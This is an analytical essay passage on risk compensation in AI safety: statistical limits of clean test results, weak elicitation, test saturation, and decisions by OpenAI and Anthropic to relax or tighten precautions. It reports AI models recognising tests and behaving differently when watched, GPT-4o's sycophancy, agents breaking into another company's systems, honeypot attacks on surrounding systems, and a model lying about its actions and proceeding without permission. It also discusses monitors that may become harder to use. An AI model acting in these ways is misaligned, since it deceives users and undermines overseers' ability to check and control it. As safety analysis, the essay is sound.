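| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

A clean result is likely in both of the last two rows, so the tests can hardly distinguish a model that will fail 100 times from one that will fail 10 times.

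NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. All 24 flights before Challenger's last returned safely, but that record was compatible with both estimates. It gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight, and even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe returns. The seal erosion found on earlier flights was much better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. Feynman argued that if the risk was not tiny, flights should show troubles and near failures, and they did.

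Showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous amount of testing. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it would take 275 million miles of driving to be 95% confident that self-driving cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles.

The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report that found none. If the people grading an AI model's answers spot only half of the harmful ones, 1,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 500 would with perfect grading, and the upper bound doubles to 0.6%.

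Testers can learn more from a clean result by repeating the same questions. A question that draws a harmful answer once in 200 attempts will almost always look safe if the testers ask it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated such probabilities for a small set of questions, then used the riskiest ones to predict the risk from the worst question in a much larger set. When they used a sample of 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler one. It improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the larger set contains the same kind of questions as the sample.

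### Why changed conditions weaken the bound

The 3/n rule applies only to uses that resemble the tests, and that range can be narrow. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the records for a self-driving car's safety monitor cover one version of the software, at city junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres a second. Even a slightly higher speed counts as a different set of conditions.

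Suppose an AI agent is tested on 1,000 tasks, all of them short, but a tenth of its real work consists of long tasks. The results set no upper limit on its failure rate for long tasks. If it fails at 2% of them, a million uses will include 2,000 failures that no amount of testing on short tasks would have revealed.

Tests may also be less independent than they look. If testers word each of 50 scenarios in 20 ways, they have 1,000 tests. But if the model handles all 20 versions of a scenario the same way, they have only 50 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6% instead of 0.3%, so a million uses could include about 60,000 failures.

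A company may respond to clean tests by letting its agent work for hours without approval, or by opening it to more customers, some of whom will try to make it misbehave. Either change moves the agent away from the conditions in which it was safe. The bound from those tests may still hold for the old uses, but it is weak evidence of safety in the new ones.

### Tests that do not draw out what a model can do

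Testing an AI model has some problems that testing a rubber seal does not. One is weak elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities, for example with better prompts, extra tools or more attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, explains that doing this well helps testers avoid underestimating what a model can do.

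Testers usually limit how long an agent can work on a task, often by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. Until recently this made little difference, because agents soon got stuck. But in March 2026 AISI reported that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tasks. In May it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI acknowledged that testing with this cap understates what the most advanced models can do.

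A token cap hides the most about what an agent can do on long tasks. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* (The Decoder) reports that a task that takes an expert an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions. An agent with 2.5 million tokens would run out less than 1% of the way into a typical week-long task. Its failure would show only that it could not do the task on that budget, but a criminal or a foreign government might be willing to pay for more.

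Larger computing budgets do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Larger budgets helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. Hacking is therefore one of the areas where a low score is least reassuring.

### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model which were which and measured how well its answers separated the two groups. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

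These figures measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently when they do. The transcripts of real use came from public sources, so they may not be typical of any company's customers. A model could also hide this ability by deliberately giving wrong answers.

In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

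A clean result could greatly overstate the margin if a model did behave better in tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 100 of the 1,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognised every test, the clean result would put no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

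Test awareness can also make it harder to judge whether a safety measure works. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test. But Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make a model behave worse in a simulation, because it realises that its actions have no consequences.

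### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that the results no longer show which model is stronger. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model solved about 100% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench set, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use current hacking benchmarks to track progress.

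Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks. The Cybench score was already 100%, so it could not rise to reflect this. Someone who looked only at Cybench would have concluded that the two models were equally capable and that there was as much margin as before.

When a company's tests are saturated, it may have to rely on opinions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its junior researchers. Most of the company's tests of this ability were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That sample is small and not independent, although people who use a model every day may learn more about its weaknesses than any benchmark shows.

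A saturated test can also make a model look dangerous. In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training took a test of its ability to run influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a danger threshold. Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated. Developers can treat a high score on an easy test as a reason for caution, but it would be a mistake to conclude from equal scores that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

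### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's rules show how hard it is to put a number on an AI model's safety margin. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with dangerous abilities and included a scaling buffer. Tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from a dangerous ability. Effective computing power accounts for better training methods as well as more chips.

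In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations and, in the same update, reviewed how well it had followed its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

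Anthropic believed the missing buffer posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need numerical predictions in future. It also thought the missing techniques were unlikely to have led it to underestimate its models substantially.

This is a reasonable defence if the models of 2024 were far from any dangerous ability. But the buffer was supposed to establish how far away they were, so the company was relying on its judgement instead of the measurement it had promised. Smooth progress is also a weaker assumption for later models, given the leap that Anthropic reported in 2026. Anthropic disclosed the missing buffer itself, and no harm is known to have come from it. There is also no evidence that the company took more risk because it believed the buffer was there. But for about a year, anyone who relied on the policy would have believed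 that the company had a margin it had not measured.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. This uncertainty about the margin had led it to take an extra precaution, a commitment to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models.

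### When a clean record does justify less checking

A clean record can be a good reason to check less when mistakes are cheap. Suppose an agent has entered 1,000 receipts in a company's accounts, and a bookkeeper has checked them all and found no errors. The upper bound on the agent's error rate is 0.3%. If an error costs $20 to fix, the expected loss is at most 6 cents a receipt. If checking a receipt costs 50 cents, checking every receipt is no longer worthwhile.

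If the agent is making payments and an error costs $10,000, the same record allows an expected loss of up to $30 a payment, and she should carry on. In general, checking everything stops being worthwhile once

3/n × cost of a failure < cost of a check

For the payments, this would take 60,000 clean results. For a failure that could kill thousands of people, no practical number would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the agent's work stays the same and that she would have noticed any errors. The second assumption is doubtful if her attention fades, as reviewers' attention often does.

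A clean record can be much more convincing if there were already good reasons to trust the system. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that confidence in software can keep growing towards certainty as it runs without failure, provided that there was already some reason to think it might be free of faults. Suppose a program either never fails or fails once in 100 uses, and engineers who have studied its design think the two are equally likely. After 300 clean uses, they can be 95% sure that it never fails. If they had started with only a 5% chance that it was faultless, they would now be 52% sure. If they had started with an even chance but the faulty version failed only once in 10,000 uses, 300 clean uses would make them only 51% sure.

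A clean record also supports a small expansion better than a large one. After 1,000 clean uses, the bound allows an average of at most 0.3 failures in the next 100 uses, but 3,000 in the next million. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which developers release self-driving cars in stages and use each stage's safe driving to justify the next. Releasing in stages limits the harm while there is little evidence, as long as each stage is similar enough to the one before.

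Evidence can carry over to a new version too. Salako and Muhammad cite work on using a vehicle's safe record before a change to support claims about its safety afterwards, if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. Such a reason is harder to find for an AI model, because retraining it to do one thing better can change its behaviour elsewhere. Testers who don't have time to assess an update fully could repeat a broad sample of the old tests and try the new uses customers will have for it. If the results match the earlier ones and the new uses are similar to the old, the testers have some grounds for relying on the old record for what they didn't retest.

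## Have laboratories relaxed precautions because they saw spare margin?

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would relax restrictions on ChatGPT because it had dealt with the danger that had prompted them. This is the clearest public case of a laboratory planning to use spare margin. Most other decisions that laboratories have publicly explained had at least partly different causes.

Nobody has the data to calculate an offset for these decisions, so the evidence consists of what the laboratories did and the reasons they gave. The useful questions about each decision are what margin the laboratory saw, which precaution it relaxed, whether it gave the margin as its reason, what else could explain the decision and what happened next. A commercial motive is compatible with risk compensation, because drivers with better brakes also speed up to gain something. An alternative explanation has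 to imply that the laboratory would have done the same thing without the margin.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

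OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Before the release, the update went through automated tests, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and an A/B test that compared a small number of real users' reactions to the update with reactions to the old version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

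OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' judgment.

The apparent safety margin was not real, and the A/B test was a poor way to detect the problem. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could improve a model's results in such a test. The test was also small, so it could easily have missed rare but serious harms.

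This is a weak example of risk compensation, because OpenAI ran its usual checks and gave too little weight to the one that raised a doubt, rather than dropping a check because earlier results were good. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and it did not announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle. That might suggest that routine had made it less careful, but OpenAI does not give this as a cause. Its account of the training is closer to the nuclear experts' worry about changes that add up. Several modifications had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

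By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also tightened its release rules. Sycophancy tests would become part of the process, problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release, and OpenAI committed to acting on testers' impressions even when an A/B test looked good.

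### Relaxing the restrictions on ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive in 2025 after reports that people in a mental health crisis had harmed themselves or others after using it. On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said that because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*).

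ChatGPT would get more personality and behave more in the ways people had liked in GPT-4o. It would also answer some requests it had refused before, and verified adults would eventually be able to ask for erotica.

OpenAI therefore saw a margin, named the precautions it would relax and gave the margin as its reason. It also had commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, and Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (2025) reported that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit products. Pressure from rivals might have led OpenAI to make the change even without new safety tools, but Altman presented the restrictions as a response to one danger and said that progress against it made lifting them safe.

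Such a decision can be sensible if the company can reliably tell which users are vulnerable, because it can then keep the restrictions for them and lift them for everyone else with little loss of safety. Keegan points out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues* that OpenAI had announced a 120-day plan for new mental health protections only a little over a month earlier. That left little time to find out how well the new tools worked in practice.

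OpenAI's plan for erotica relied partly on using AI to estimate users' ages and keep minors out. In March 2026 it shelved this "adult mode" indefinitely. The system had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites the Financial Times. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that could give about 12 million children access. The Next Web (2026) reports an error rate of about 10%, which would lower that figure to about 10 million.

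OpenAI had other reasons for stopping besides the error rate. Its advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed adult mode, and employees and investors had raised concerns about its effect on society. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September 2026.

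For younger users, OpenAI tightened its precautions instead. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). After extensive testing, the child safety group Common Sense Media said that this version failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

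The announcement is strong evidence that a laboratory can treat progress on safety as a reason to loosen restrictions before it knows how large that progress is. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory then takes the extra risk, because other people inside and around the company stopped the plan for erotica before it could harm any user.

### Six months between evaluations instead of three

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

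Anthropic said that a longer interval between evaluations would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Its latest evaluations had been three days late, and the delay had allowed its teams to get better at drawing out what the models could do. The argument is fair, because some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, and a careful test every six months may be worth more than a careless one every three.

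But an extra two weeks would have covered a three-day delay. With the longer interval, a dangerous ability that appears just after one evaluation could now go unnoticed for up to six months if nothing else prompts a test. Anthropic could have kept the shorter interval and hired more testers, although people with the right skills may have been hard to find.

Spare margin may still have contributed indirectly. In the same review, Anthropic judged that the late tests and its other lapses had posed minimal risk, and it concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. A company that thought its models were close to a dangerous ability would probably have been less willing to wait longer between tests. Anthropic chose the longer wait even though it had just found that it could not confidently measure its scaling buffer, so it had no firm figure for how much waiting was safe. No harm is known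 to have followed. This is at most a mild example of risk compensation, and it would be unfair to treat it as an admission that the company relaxed because it felt safe.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own set of safety rules, has two high ratings for hacking ability, "High" and, above it, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In September 2026 the company released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, and cited better safeguards as its justification.

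The release followed a period of greater caution. During a hacking test that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

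On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also said that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Two days later the company released what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards before a Critical model is released, so progress on safeguards is meant to make it possible to release a more dangerous model. Trammell's model of a single developer follows the same logic, except that the developer chooses how much capability to add. OpenAI began building Astra before it knew about the Critical rating, so better safeguards may have determined when and how widely it released the model more than how capable it made it.

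The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Astra's gain in safety its greater ability could offset. OpenAI tried to trick Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and Sol refused 59%, so out of 100 attempts, Astra would help with 8.5 and Sol with 41.

If help from Astra were no more dangerous than help from GPT-5.6 Sol, harm would fall by 79%. If it were twice as dangerous, the 8.5 successes would do as much harm as 17 by the older model, which would offset about 26% of the gain. Help from Astra would have to be nearly five times as dangerous to cancel the whole gain. That is possible, because Astra can break into well-protected systems on its own, and criminals may also try harder to misuse a better tool. But the calculation covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers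 that block dangerous requests, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

Some of the evidence about Astra's own behaviour was very favourable. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a very hard hacking task and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That difference is substantial evidence, but OpenAI modelled the tests on an incident it already knew about, so they are better evidence that it had fixed that problem than that Astra has no others.

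One safeguard may also have become weaker just as OpenAI came to rely on it more. The company watches Astra's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra is harder to monitor in this way.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release Astra. It sees sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI (2026) had also built always-on agents called "dots" on Astra. This widened the use of a Critical model within four weeks of its release, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did so because those weeks had been free of incidents.

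At about the same time, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and it pushed ahead without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company therefore did not treat its improved safeguards as enough on their own to justify releasing a model. Seven weeks later it published the safety documentation for the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

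### Anthropic's argument about Mythos

Anthropic has also used both safeguards and a good record as evidence that its most capable models, the Mythos series, are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals mainly with Mythos 5 and another system called Model 2. Part of the report examines the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic bases its argument partly on experience with its earlier models, which suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones, and partly on direct tests of the new models. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

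The first weakness matters most for the step that relies on earlier models, because their good record is weak evidence about a model that differs sharply from them. Anthropic does not rely on that record alone, because it also tested the new models.

This is still an argument about how much margin there is, and Anthropic does not present it as a reason to drop a particular precaution. On 30 November the company instead added a precaution. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

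### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic weakened its most important promise in February 2026, when its safety margin was shrinking. Since 2023, it had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language.

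Anthropic (2026) explained that the original policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But three problems remained:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests were not enough to establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available.
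- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that models crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, politicians had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first.
- **Requirements beyond one company's reach.** The strictest level of protection against theft in a scale by the research organisation RAND was "currently not possible", according to RAND itself, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

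Anthropic argued that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its new policy therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic did not say it had margin to spare, and it thought the industry as a whole needed stronger precautions than Anthropic could adopt alone, so none of this is risk compensation. The decision fits much better with the theory of competition between developers, in which a company takes a risk because its rivals would take it anyway.

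In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, partly defended the change but thought that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

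They defend dropping the old promise by arguing that it was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They considered whether Anthropic should keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

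They also saw value in two new publications from the company, a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals with target dates. The company has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. This supports the defence, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had been met.

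Williams and Freund thought that a company with Anthropic's view of competition should push harder for regulation. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require audits and limit how fast developers may advance. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause that Anthropic announced the same day covers only the general release of new models, so it is much narrower than the one its old policy implied. Even so, the company paused releases alone nine months after arguing that acting alone could be self-defeating, so its February policy change was a poor predictor of what it would do.

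### When crossing a threshold is expensive

Williams and Freund say Anthropic also changed the policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Even an honest company can have reason to want stronger evidence before it takes a more burdensome precaution. Suppose it would lose 100 points by releasing a model past the threshold without the right safeguards. If it would lose 5 points by adopting the safeguards, it should adopt them once it thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the required response is a pause that would lose it 80 points, it should pause only when the chance is above 80%. If ambiguous tests left the chance at about 50%, the company would adopt the safeguards but reject the pause.

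The company's calculation may still be wrong for everyone else. If a failure would do 1,000 points of harm to the world, and only 100 of those fall on the company, the pause is worthwhile for the world when the chance of failure is above 8%. The company also estimates that chance itself, and its staff have good reason to hope it is low.

Anthropic's decisions broadly fit this pattern. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against its models being stolen or helping with chemical and biological weapons. It says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that ASL-3 was possible at a reasonable cost. It gave up its promise only for the later, more expensive levels.

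Anthropic also changed its policy twice at convenient times. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it amended the policy so that the security standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only those working for a foreign state. In February 2026, two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress. If a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger.

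Redrawing the threshold increased the distance to the limit without making the models any safer, just as NASA's apparent margin grew when it stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure. A company may still have good reasons to redraw a threshold that turned out to be badly defined, and the new risk reports may cover much of the same material.

Removing the burdensome response should make it easier for a laboratory to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. One possible sign of this is that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written report that cites the Financial Times. But Anthropic's models had also become more capable by then, so this could have happened under the old rules.

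### Precautions that laboratories kept or tightened

Laboratories have often become stricter, usually when the evidence of safety was poor or unclear. Examples include Anthropic's use of ASL-3 and OpenAI's response in August 2026, when it could not yet say whether Astra was Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's response could be the first time that a leading laboratory had committed to slowing the release of a model because of its hacking ability.

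These precautions took substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors its most capable models during training and testing, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

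Such decisions are evidence against the idea that laboratories only loosen their rules, but not against risk compensation, which also predicts that people take more care when an activity seems more dangerous, as Swedish drivers did in 1967. A better counterexample to risk compensation would be a laboratory that kept a burdensome precaution even though its results showed no problems.

Astra comes closest to a case of visible spare margin. It never attacked the surrounding systems in the honeypot tests, and it never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. OpenAI nevertheless added monitors that can stop the model in ordinary use, accepting that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and withheld Astra's best hacking abilities from most customers. However, the company had just suffered a serious incident with other models, and Astra's hacking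 ability was itself a reason for concern, so the overall evidence was far from reassuring.

Anthropic's November pause has more than one plausible explanation as well. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, had criticised it for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Concern about its reputation could have encouraged caution whatever its tests showed. It would be inconsistent to look for hidden motives only when a laboratory loosens its rules.

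### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases show that a laboratory sometimes treats progress on safety as a reason to relax restrictions or release a more dangerous model, but not how often this happens or how much of the safety gain it cancels.

These examples come from only two companies, and they are not a fair sample of those companies' decisions. The GPT-4o update is well documented because it went wrong in public and OpenAI explained why. Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of updates that passed their tests and did no harm. The most likely form of risk compensation may also leave no public trace. For example, testers might spend four days on a model instead of six because the last one was fine, without the company changing any policy or announcing anything.

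Stated reasons are imperfect evidence too. A company that wants to release a product for commercial reasons will point to its safeguards, whether or not they affected the decision. It may also describe relaxing a precaution as an improvement in quality when the real reason was that the staff involved felt no hurry.

One way to avoid choosing only striking cases is to look at every decision of one kind. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and these are the seven revisions it made up to May 2026:

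| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubled the interval between evaluations to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the implied commitment to pause; added risk reports and public safety goals |
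| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave the trust that helps oversee the company more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Three of the seven versions (2.0, 2.2 and 3.0) clearly loosened something. The log does not list spare margin as the main reason for any of the three. Version 3.0 also added new duties. It is hard to tell from the log whether the revised threshold in version 3.3 is stricter or looser. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons among the changes since the previous report.

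The log therefore offers little support for the idea that Anthropic writes weaker rules because it feels safe. It is less informative about how the company applies them. A laboratory can use up margin within its existing rules, just as a driver with better brakes can speed up without a change in the speed limit.

OpenAI's planned changes to Astra's safeguards offer a chance to watch for this. OpenAI said the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and that it plans to adjust them to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access. Removing only false alarms would let users get more done with no loss of safety. But if OpenAI relaxes the monitors because months have passed without an incident, it will be relying on a record that those monitors helped produce.

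## How to keep a safety margin from being spent

Google's software teams use up a safety margin on purpose. They set a reliability target for each service and treat the failures that the target allows as an error budget. A target of 99.9%, for example, allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days.

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a team may release changes as long as some of its error budget remains. Each release puts that budget at risk, because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018). The policy requires a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks to stop all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Google Cloud (2018) describes such a freeze as a drastic last resort.

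The error budget is meant to settle a standing dispute between developers, whom Google judges largely on how fast they release features, and reliability engineers, whom it judges largely on how rarely the service fails. Developers can take more risks while the budget is large, but when it is nearly gone they ask for more testing themselves, because another outage would hold up their own launch.

This is deliberate risk compensation. Google treats the target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because reliability that users cannot notice still slows down new features. In Google Cloud's example, a service has a 99.9% target and background errors use half its budget, leaving about 22 minutes a month for failures caused by releases. Halving the background errors would leave about 32 minutes. If developers used all of it, the total would stay at 43 minutes, an offset of 100%, and users would get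 more features instead of a more reliable service.

An error budget is a harm allowance, and loosening the reliability target increases it. Google lets a team do this if it has trouble launching features. Moving from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the budget to 86 minutes without making the service any better.

### Why Google switched off a reliable service

Chubby is a program that helps Google's other services coordinate, for instance by settling which of several computers may change a shared file. It failed so rarely that engineers built services that could not work without it, and those services failed when it did. Google now keeps Chubby from doing much better than its reliability target. If real failures have not used up its allowed downtime in a given quarter, engineers take it down deliberately. Teams soon find out whether their services depend on Chubby, during an outage that Google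 controls.

Chubby's target had always allowed for some failures, but its record suggested that it would never fail. Google's *Service Level Objectives* concludes that "users build on the reality of what you offer", whatever the published target. The planned outages therefore address an apparent margin, which users inferred from Chubby's record. But people lose a working service during these outages, which reveal only the dependencies that matter when an outage is short.

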